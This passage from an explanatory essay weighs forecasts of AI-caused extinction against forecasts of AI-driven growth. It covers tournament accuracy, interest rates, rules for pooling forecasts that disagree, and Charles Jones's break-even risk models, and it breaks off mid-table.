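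One way to choose between the forecasts is to check how the same people did on questions with nearer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, on topics such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, which gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. Even a clear win for either group would have been only modest evidence about extinction, because predicting a benchmark and predicting a takeover may require different skills.

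Short-run questions can also act as indicators. The adversarial collaboration looked for questions whose answers would change people's views about catastrophe by 2100. A person's possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Suppose someone at 20% sees a 30% chance of a warning sign that would raise their estimate to 35%. If the sign doesn't appear, they should drop to 13.6%, since 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 13.6% is 20%. A sceptic at 0.12% could raise their estimate tenfold after seeing the same sign and still only reach 1.2%. A good indicator can therefore matter to both sides without removing most of their disagreement.

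An indicator may also inform only one part of the forecast. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Within three years, Moll and Imas cited OpenAI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, as evidence that an explosion in capabilities had begun. The solution is a good reason to expect transformative AI sooner, but it doesn't show how likely such AI is to take over or whether its goals would conflict with people's.

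Forecasters can also predict each other's answers, and these predictions can be scored right away. The tournament paid people for guessing the probabilities that the other group would report, partly to make them study that group's arguments. This is a sensible test of whether people understand their opponents but a poor way to measure the risk itself, because a forecaster who matches the panel's answer is rewarded even if the panel is wrong. Someone who expects the panel to settle on 0.4% earns most by writing 0.4%, even with good private reasons for thinking the risk is 10%.

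### What interest rates reveal

Financial markets give another kind of evidence, because people who expect extinction have a reason to borrow. They can spend the money now and, if they are right, never repay it. People who expect to be much richer also have a reason to borrow, since repaying will be easier later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that an approaching transformation, good or bad, should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They concluded that long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI soon.

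In the simplest version, with steady growth *g* and a constant hazard rate *h*, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *h*.

Here *ρ* measures impatience and *γ* is risk aversion, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If impatience is 1% a year and *γ* is 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. Growth of 10% gives 11%, but so does 2% growth with an 8% annual chance of extinction, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether it reflects rapid growth or a risk of extinction.

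The running example has several branches, so the calculation uses the average value of a payment in 25 years. With *γ* = 1, a unit of consumption is worth 1/*c* to someone already consuming *c*, and nothing after extinction. For Proceed the average is 0.70/12.18 + 0.27/1.65, or 0.221. The corresponding interest rate is

1% − ln(0.221)/25 ≈ 7.0%.

The interest rate under Hold back is 3%. Under Proceed, it would be 6.9% if there were no extinction risk and the relative odds of rapid and ordinary growth stayed the same. The 3% chance of extinction adds about a tenth of a percentage point, far too little for an analyst to distinguish from everything else that moves bond markets. Raising that chance to 30% would bring the rate to only about 8.3%.

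Low rates are thus fair evidence that investors don't expect a boom shared by the people who save and lend. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary savers would have less reason to borrow against higher future income, and rates might rise less than the formula predicts. Low rates are weak evidence about a small risk of extinction. Both inferences assume that investors have thought about these outcomes and are willing to bet on them over decades.

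### Economists and AI experts on growth

Growth forecasts are easier to score than extinction forecasts. Karger and colleagues, whose survey of economists supplied the growth percentiles quoted earlier, also surveyed 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They ran the surveys from October 2025 to February 2026. The AI experts' median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was 3.0% a year, half a percentage point above the economists'. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecasts were 5.3% for AI experts, 4.0% for superforecasters and 3.5% for economists.

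The median AI expert thus expects growth well below 10% even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%, and the median of the AI experts' 90th-percentile forecasts for the late 2040s was 9.3%. The sample may not be representative, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists to match the experience and region of the people they had invited, but reweighting can't correct for opinions they didn't observe.

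These growth forecasts are not conditional on human survival. Respondents gave all-things-considered forecasts as well as forecasts for each speed of AI progress, and some economists mentioned existential risk as a possible drag on GDP. If a respondent gives extinction a 3% chance and ranks it below every growth rate, their overall median is the 48th percentile of growth among futures in which humanity survives, a negligible difference from the median of those futures. At a 20% chance, it is about the 38th percentile, so someone that worried should state a separate growth forecast conditional on survival.

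Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast a more extreme event, growth of the world economy by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25%. A year of such growth followed by extinction would count as a yes, so the 25% can't be used as the probability of a boom that humanity survives.

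Moll and Imas list several predictions from inside the AI industry that are higher still. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could bring growth of 10–15% a year. In his essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner raises the possibility of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to allow for repeated doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. These are mostly statements about what could happen, without a probability. Amodei is also among the company heads with a p(doom) of about 10–25%, so his growth figure presumably describes the futures that go well.

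### The dispute over double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI is improving extremely fast and that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth, but they doubt such growth will come within 10 to 15 years. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6% a year. They suspect most people would forecast a lower growth rate if they first asked themselves how much richer everyone would be in 15 years.

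Their economic argument is that the tasks AI can't yet do limit growth. In the simplest case, all tasks are needed in fixed proportions and workers can move freely between them. If machines take over half the work at no cost, the workers move to the other half and output doubles. If machines take over 90%, output rises tenfold. Spread over 15 years, and leaving aside ordinary growth, these gains are the same 4.7% and 16.6% a year. Growth of 10% a year for 15 years would require machines to take over about three-quarters of all work. Real economies can substitute some goods for others, so the limit is less strict, but the example shows how much the last tenth of the work can hold back growth.

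For double-digit growth, Moll and Imas think five conditions must hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself improve explosively.

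Moll and Imas's five conditions form a chain that calls for the same care as Carlsmith's chain for AI catastrophe. The conditions are likely to hold or fail together, since AI that can automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. Moll and Imas don't assign probabilities to the conditions, so there is no product of probabilities to check. The conditions also don't include human survival, so their 4–5% baseline is best read as a forecast that assumes humans survive.

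Economic models haven't settled the issue. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in simulations with its GATE model, such bottlenecks slowed growth less than its researchers had expected. The economists Jones and Tonetti put far more weight on them. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their resulting forecasts are that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion may be detectable some time after 2100. But Asterisk's article notes that Jones and Tonetti's model can produce growth above 20% under other assumptions. The result depends heavily on how easily the economy can work around the tasks that AI does badly, and past automation may be a poor guide to that.

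Recent data slightly favour the sceptics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based on analysis mostly completed in June 2026, finds that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Moll and Imas would expect a small effect today, but so would people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s. The *Asterisk* article, written by a sceptic, argues that the arguments on both sides are too weak to move anyone far from their starting beliefs.

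In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others on whether AI will bring explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. The odds imply a probability of 20%, though presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

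The bet has no extinction clause and no escrow, so nobody pays if everyone dies before it is settled. The 20% is therefore the probability of fast growth conditional on someone surviving to settle the bet. With a 3% chance of extinction before then, the fast-growth side would break even at a 19.4% overall chance of fast growth. The terms count only humans in the population, so if a catastrophe killed 15% of Americans within a year while machines kept output steady, GDP per person would rise by almost 18% and the fast-growth side would win.

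These forecasts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and someone could agree with them and still give a 25% chance to a year of 15% growth this century. The running example falls in between, with growth averaging 10% over 25 years. If growth is 4.5% a year for the first 15 years, it must average about 18% over the next ten to reach the same level.

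If the rapid branch grows by 4.5% a year, consumption after 25 years is 3.08 times today's level instead of 12.18 times. This lowers the break-even extinction risk from 82% to 39% for a planner who maximises expected consumption. The risk such a planner would accept therefore depends on the disputed growth rate, even if estimates of extinction risk stay the same.

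## Combining forecasts that disagree and reporting the result

A planner who consults several people about extinction has to turn their answers into one probability, which statisticians call pooling. Suppose four forecasters put the chance of extinction within 25 years at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. These figures are made up, but real forecasters disagree at least this much. Three common pooling rules give very different results:

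| Pooling rule | Result | If the lowest forecast were one in a million | If the highest forecast were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the planner converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the four odds together, takes the fourth root and converts the result back to a probability. The odds here are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1. The fourth root of their product is 0.027, which is a probability of 2.6%.

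A planner whose break-even extinction risk is 5% would hold back if they combined the forecasts using the arithmetic mean, but would go ahead if they used either of the other rules.

### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is right if one forecaster has the correct model, the others add nothing, and the planner has no idea which forecaster that is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging on these grounds. In the example, the 50% forecast supplies 12.5 of the 14 percentage points, so the result depends on whether that forecaster has a one-in-four chance of being right. A commenter on the essay objected that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the tickets look worth buying.

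The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. With few forecasters, it can also change sharply when one more is added. A fifth forecaster who said 0.5% would lower the median from 3% to 1%, and one who said 20% would raise it to 5%.

The geometric mean of odds treats a very low forecast as strong evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes this kind of pooling as averaging the forecasters' evidence. Lowering one forecast from 1% to 0.1% divides the pooled odds by about as much as raising it from 1% to 9% would multiply them. That makes sense if the forecaster at 0.1% knows something the others don't, but less so if that forecaster is merely overconfident. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled result zero, whatever the others think.

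No rule has every property that people would like. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, discusses three:

- If all the forecasters agree, the pooled forecast matches theirs.
- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities they gave for that event.
- If they all learn the same evidence, it makes no difference whether they pool before or after updating on it.

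No pooling rule has all three. Averaging lacks the last property and geometric pooling lacks the second.

A planner can average forecasts consistently by adjusting the forecasters' weights as evidence arrives. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as it is otherwise. A planner who averages first and then updates goes from 14% to 62%. If each forecaster updates first and the weights stay equal, the average is only 34%. The geometric rule gives 21% in either order. But the forecaster at 50% had expected this evidence more than the others did, so Bayes' rule raises that forecaster's weight from 25% to 61%, and the weighted average is again 62%.

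Geometric pooling has a weakness that is harder to repair. Disagreement about growth can change the pooled estimate of extinction. With three or more outcomes, the planner takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the four forecasters keep their extinction estimates but disagree about growth. Two put the chance of rapid growth, if people survive, at 90%, and two put it at 10%. Pooling across extinction, rapid growth and ordinary growth gives extinction 4.3% instead of 2.6%, although nobody has changed their mind about it. The discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* includes the same complaint, that the answer depends on which other questions people were asked. A planner who prefers geometric pooling should pool extinction against survival first, and pool the growth forecasts separately.

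### What the tests show

On questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds tends to be more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It beat both in 2014, when Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent predictions improved the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122, a bigger gain than switching to the geometric mean of odds.

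These tests are weak evidence about extinction because they use ordinary questions, on which forecasters rarely give a probability as low as one in a million and usually have a reason when they do. The tests also reward accuracy averaged over many questions, whereas a planner facing a single high-stakes decision cares about the probability itself. Neyman and Roughgarden show that each scoring rule has a matching pooling rule. The arithmetic mean matches the Brier score, which treats 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same, while geometric pooling matches the logarithmic score, which treats them as very different.

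Sometimes the best pooled estimate lies outside the range of the forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Together, their evidence justifies 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the planner also needs to know where the experts started and how much of their information overlaps.

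Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, work out how much accuracy a planner can guarantee without knowing how much the experts' information overlaps. They assume, roughly, that each additional expert's information is worth less than the last. With four experts, trusting one at random guarantees 25% of the improvement over the starting estimate that someone with all their information would achieve. Averaging the forecasts guarantees 41%, and moving the average further from the starting estimate, which forecasters call extremizing, guarantees 49%.

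Extremizing is hard to apply to extinction because nobody agrees on the starting estimate. If the planner increases the distance between the starting estimate and the 14% average by half, a starting estimate of 5% gives a final forecast of 18.5%, while one of 30% gives 6%. There is also little reason to extremize when forecasters have all read the same arguments, as people who study AI risk mostly have.

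For a one-time decision about extinction, the arithmetic mean seems the better starting point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and adversarial collaboration, months of exchanging arguments barely moved either side. This suggests that they disagree more because they have different models of the world than because each side lacks the other's information. But the planner needs a reason to weight the forecasters equally. Giving the forecaster at 50% a weight of 5%, and dividing the rest equally among the others, lowers the mean from 14% to 4.4%.

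### When the spread of p(doom) matters

Some people prefer to give a distribution over p(doom) instead of a single figure. Suppose a planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Write *S* for the expected utility of the futures in which people survive and *E* for the utility of extinction. Expected utility is then

½(0.99*S* + 0.01*E*) + ½(0.95*S* + 0.05*E*) = 0.97*S* + 0.03*E*.

The planner would get the same result from a risk known to be 3%. For a single choice by expected utility, only the mean risk matters, as long as *S* is the same in both cases. If the riskier case also brings faster growth, the planner has to value each case separately before averaging.

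The spread among forecasts matters if the planner can learn something before choosing. Suppose a planner has a break-even risk of 10% and gives the four forecasts equal weight. Their mean is 14%, so the planner holds back. If research could show which forecaster was right, the planner would go ahead in three cases out of four and hold back only if the 50% forecast was right. The overall chance of extinction would then be 1.5%. In this example, the information is worth about 60% of the gain from a boom with no extinction risk. If all four forecasters had said 14%, research into which of them was right would have no value.

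The spread also matters when people face the same risk repeatedly. Suppose each of the four forecasts gives the risk of extinction from every new generation of AI. If the risk were known to be 14% each time, the chance of surviving ten generations would be 22%. If one of the four forecasters is right and the planner doesn't know which, the chance is 62%, because three of the four possible risks are fairly low. Surviving one generation would be evidence for the lower forecasts, so the estimated risk for the next would fall to 9%.

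Some decision rules also penalise uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which is called ambiguity aversion. Under those rules, a known probability of 14% and a 14% average of differing forecasts can lead to different choices, even when there is only one decision and no chance to learn more.

### Did a simulation "dissolve" AI risk?

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used a distribution over p(doom) to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people concerned about AI believe. Bates asked 42 people from the AI risk community to estimate the probability of each step in a chain based on Carlsmith's, assuming AGI is invented. Multiplying the summary answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer for each step.

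One low answer makes the product low, and high answers elsewhere can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%. Bates gave the geometric mean of the artificial forecasts, 1.6%, as the headline estimate.

Critics accepted that the distribution was lopsided but objected to the headline figure of 1.6%. About 5% of the artificial forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. If each forecast is equally likely to be right, these contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. In the version of the essay that critics examined, the arithmetic mean was 9.65%, which is the figure to use for a bet or for a one-time choice by expected utility.

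Random picking doesn't lower this mean by itself, because the mean of the products equals the product of the mean answers when the draws are independent. The 18.7% seems to be higher than 9.65% because Bates summarised the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, which exceeds the ordinary average when most answers are high. Both the high starting figure and the low headline therefore depend heavily on the choice of average.

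Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the distribution, since a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different plans. This is right if people can find out which world they are in, and Bates recommends spending more on finding out. But the artificial forecasts are a poor guide to how likely each world is, because they may combine a pessimist's view of one step with an optimist's view of the next, producing a forecast that nobody holds. If some people are pessimistic about every step and others are optimistic about every step, this mixing also makes the average too low when every step has to go wrong, just as ignoring a common cause does. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

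### Why fan charts and growth-at-risk hide extinction

Central banks have well-tested ways to report uncertain growth. A fan chart, which the Bank of England popularised in the 1990s, surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands that widen over time. The bands usually cover the middle 90% of the probability. A 3% chance of extinction falls entirely within the unshaded 5% at the bottom, so the chart does not show it, just as the survey percentiles did not.

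Growth-at-risk is a low percentile of future growth, often the 5th, which economists use to show how severe a downturn might become when financial conditions are poor. If growth conditional on survival is normally distributed with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, growth-at-risk is −1.3%. Adding a 3% chance of extinction moves the 5th percentile of all outcomes to roughly the 2nd percentile of outcomes with survival, which lowers growth-at-risk to −2.1%. A reader would mistake this for a somewhat deeper recession. If the chance of extinction exceeds 5%, the 5th percentile is extinction, so growth-at-risk is undefined.

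A forecaster can draw the fan chart for growth conditional on survival and plot the cumulative probability of extinction beside it on its own scale. This is simpler than adding more percentiles to a single fan. Even if the 1st percentile were added and labeled "extinction", readers couldn't tell whether the probability was 1% or 4%.

### Two published forecasts without an extinction branch

Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios in September 2026, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% above its path without AI. They gave the scenarios no probabilities, so readers who want an expected gain have to supply their own. Equal weights give 14%, while weights of 65%, 30% and 5% give about 5%. The gain within each scenario is also very uncertain. In the extreme one, it ranges from 21% to 43% depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

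The paper's percentiles come from a survey of the US public. Korinek and colleagues ran the answers of 3,259 adults through their model and got a median GDP gain of 8.6%, with the middle half of the results between 3% and 19%. This range measures disagreement between people, so it can't be read like a band on a fan chart. A quarter of the respondents gave answers that imply a gain above 19%, but that doesn't mean there is a 25% chance of such a gain. The model treats each person's answers as exact, so the results leave out how unsure each person was. It also has no extinction outcome, so it turns even the most pessimistic answers into a growth rate.

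Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that the scenarios it covers omit catastrophic risks, and that three Anthropic researchers had just warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The scenarios give readers no way to combine that warning with the growth figures.

A simulation from RAND, an American research organisation, comes closer to a full distribution. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. Sytsma ran a growth model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain inputs from wide ranges. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, where the median was 4.6%. The Agent World mean is higher than the median because some runs produced explosive growth.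 Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs.

These frequencies are only as reliable as the input ranges, some of which Sytsma labels "pure speculation". Every run also assumes that people have solved the problems of AI safety and alignment. The 5.8% forecast is therefore conditional on survival and on AI that does what people want. Sytsma says this clearly, but anyone who quotes the growth figure alone leaves the condition out.

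The omission matters most where Sytsma compares the two worlds for planners with different levels of risk aversion. A planner with a risk aversion of 0.5 would need Tool World's output to be 23% higher to find the two worlds equally good. A planner with a risk aversion of 10 would need it to be only 10% higher, a difference worth about 1.2 times GDP in 2025. According to Sytsma, Tool World's safety and other benefits would have to make up these gaps.

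The more cautious planner in this comparison worries only about slow growth, because no run ends in disaster. If Agent World also had a chance *p* of extinction at the start, with no output afterwards, its value, measured as an equivalent certain output, would be multiplied by (1 − *p*)² at a risk aversion of 0.5. Agent World would lose its advantage at an extinction risk of about 9.8%. At a risk aversion of 1 or more, Sytsma's utility function makes zero output infinitely bad, so any extinction risk at all would rule out Agent World. That result is too extreme to take literally, but it shows that a planner has to decide how bad extinction is before adding it to such a model.

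### A short template for reporting

Adding only a few lines to a forecast avoids these problems. The table below shows those lines for Proceed in the running example, assuming its 3% is the median of the four forecasts.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Event and horizon | Every human dies within 25 years because of AI; extra risk compared with Hold back |
| Probability of extinction | 3%; individual forecasts range from 0.1% to 50% |
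| Growth conditional on survival | 10th percentile 2% a year, median 10%, 90th percentile 10% |
| Pooling rule | Median; the arithmetic mean would be 14% and the geometric mean of odds 2.6% |
| Correlation assumed | Extinction happens only in an AI transition, which is 73% likely and fatal about one time in 24 |

The median and the 90th percentile of growth are the same because the example has only two growth rates. A real forecast would have a smoother distribution and might need another line for permanent disempowerment.

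With this information, readers can change a choice they disagree with and recalculate the forecast. Someone who prefers the arithmetic mean would raise the chance of extinction from 3% to 14%. If the chance of a transition stays at 73%, the added risk reduces the chance of rapid growth from 70% to 59% and leaves ordinary growth at 27%. Someone who thought extinction was equally likely with or without a transition would instead reduce rapid and ordinary growth proportionally, to 62% and 24%.

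## Calculating how much extinction risk faster growth would justify

Once the planner has a probability of extinction and a forecast of growth conditional on survival, they must decide whether the growth is worth the risk. In the running example, adding up consumption gave a break-even risk of 82%. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who also built the growth model with Tonetti mentioned earlier, instead lets extra consumption lose value as people grow richer and counts life as worth more than what people consume. He measures growth and survival on the same scale and calculates how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

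### Putting growth and survival on one scale

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Any other number would do, but life then needs a positive utility, or people would not prefer it to death. The utility of a year with consumption *c* is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1, where log is the natural logarithm. Here *γ* is again risk aversion. Someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2 and an eighth as much if it is 3. The constant *ū* sets how much better life is than death.

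To find *ū*, Jones uses the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

Here *u*′(*c*) is the utility of a small extra unit of consumption. Dividing by *u*′(*c*) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by *c* converts consumption into years.

Economists estimate how much people value their lives from what they pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. They call this amount the value of a statistical life. A 40-year-old American might have 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times that.

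If today's consumption is set at 1, marginal utility *u*′ is also 1, so today's utility must be 6. The utility function is then 6 + log *c* when risk aversion is 1, 7 − 1/*c* when it is 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) when it is 3.

Newer figures roughly support the ratio of six. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives consumption per person as $56,000 in 2023, and the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.2 million that year, which makes the ratio 5.9. If a life were still valued at $10 million, the ratio would be 4.5.

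When *γ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At *γ* = 2, today's consumption gives a utility of 6, twelve times as much gives 6.92, and infinite consumption gives 7. Unlimited growth would therefore add only one unit a year, while extinction would lose six. If the alternative were to stay at today's consumption forever, no amount of wealth would justify a risk above one in seven. At *γ* = 3, the limit is one in 13. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, because every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69.

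### How long to keep a dangerous AI running

In Jones's first model, consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year of running it carries a hazard *h* of extinction. The planner chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Consumption is then e^(*gT*), the chance of survival is e^(−*hT*), and the planner maximises

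e^(−*hT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*)).

One more year of running the AI adds *g* × *c* to consumption, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). It also brings a chance *h* of losing *u*(*c*). The planner should continue until the two are equal, and rearranging gives the stopping rule:

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*h*.

The number of people and the discount rate affect both sides equally, so they cancel out. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and at some point it is too valuable to keep risking for more growth. Jones works this out for 10% growth:

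| Risk aversion | Hazard | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% a year | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% a year | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% a year | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% a year | 0 | 1 | 0% |

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, *g*/*h* is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log *c*, so log *c* has to reach 4, which takes 40 years of growth. With *γ* = 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57%. At a 2% hazard, *g*/*h* is 5, and the planner never runs the AI because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption.

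The 33% result surprised even Jones, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow. The planner risks extinction for a fairly small expected gain. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if people survive, but the chance of survival is only two in three, so expected utility rises from 6 to 6.7.

With log utility, the planner can also accept more total risk when the AI is safer. If the hazard falls from 1% to 0.5%, the optimal time to run the AI rises from 40 years to 140, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. With *γ* = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%.

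Jones chose the 1% and 2% hazards for illustration, and the result for 2% depends on the value of a year of life. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of six, the planner with log utility would run the AI for five years at a 2% hazard and accept a risk of almost 10%.

The model also has no growth while the AI is off, which makes running it look better than it should. The essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the paper by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year and letting the risk build up over time. In one case, these changes shorten the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer runs it at all. Only growth above 2% now counts as a gain from the AI, and extinction destroys a future in which people would have become richer even without it.

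### The break-even risk of a single gamble

Many decisions about AI look more like a single gamble than a machine that people can switch off after a few years. Suppose holding back has a utility of *U*₀, and going ahead has a utility of *U*₁ if people survive and zero if they don't. The two choices are equally good when (1 − *p*) × *U*₁ = *U*₀, so the break-even extinction risk is

*p*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

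Jones's second model applies this to a choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. All the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever, and with AI it grows by 10%. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and assumes that 1% of people die each year, which together act like a discount rate of 2%.

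For *γ* = 2, a constant utility of 7 a year would be worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total. Actual utility falls short of 7 by 1/*c*, and the shortfall shrinks as people get richer. With 2% growth, the shortfall totals 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. With 10% growth, it totals 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

The table below gives the results for other cases. In the "singularity" columns, AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. Jones uses a risk aversion of 1.01 to approximate log utility.

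| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With *γ* = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the total only from 341.7 to 350, because people growing richer at 10% a year soon get close to the ceiling anyway. With *γ* at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Jones notes that much of economics uses values above 1. He also finds the planner's choice unappealing, which is understandable but only weak evidence about how quickly consumption loses value.

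### Why longer lives count for so much

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. In the last two columns of the table, it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. For *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, this raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29%.

Almost all of the increase comes from the longer lives. With the lower death rate, the combined discount rate falls to 1.5%, and a constant utility of 7 is worth 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 350. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the break-even risk would still be about 26%. Even with a ceiling on how good a year can be, people gain from living more years. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so Jones describes the two as being "in the same units".

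Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the break-even risk. Jones lowers the discount rate, after accounting for births, from 1% to −0.45% and recalculates the break-even risk for a singularity with *γ* = 2. If AI has no effect on mortality, the risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the extra years of life are also worth more.

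These high figures depend on counting additional people as a benefit. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. In his alternative example, the number of births each year is fixed and there is no discounting, but the population still doubles once lifespans double, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tries several ways of valuing population in a case where AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if each additional person counts as much as the last, and 8% in a version where each counts for less. A planner who values longer lives but not a larger population can't simply adopt Jones's 25–30%.

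The comparison also assumes that medicine never improves without AI. If ordinary research halved the death rate after 50 years, holding back would be worth 367 instead of 325, and the break-even risk for *γ* = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to about 20%.

### The break-even risks in the running example

The running example depends only on the utility of consumption after 25 years. With log utility, rapid growth gives 6 + log 12.18 = 8.5 and ordinary growth gives 6 + log 1.65 = 6.5. Average utility under Proceed, if people survive, is (70 × 8.5 + 27 × 6.5)/97 = 7.94. Hold back gives 6.5, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6.5/7.94, or about 18%. The same method gives the other two rows.

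| Risk aversion | Utility | Rapid growth | Ordinary growth | Average if people survive | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log *c* | 8.50 | 6.50 | 7.94 | 18% |
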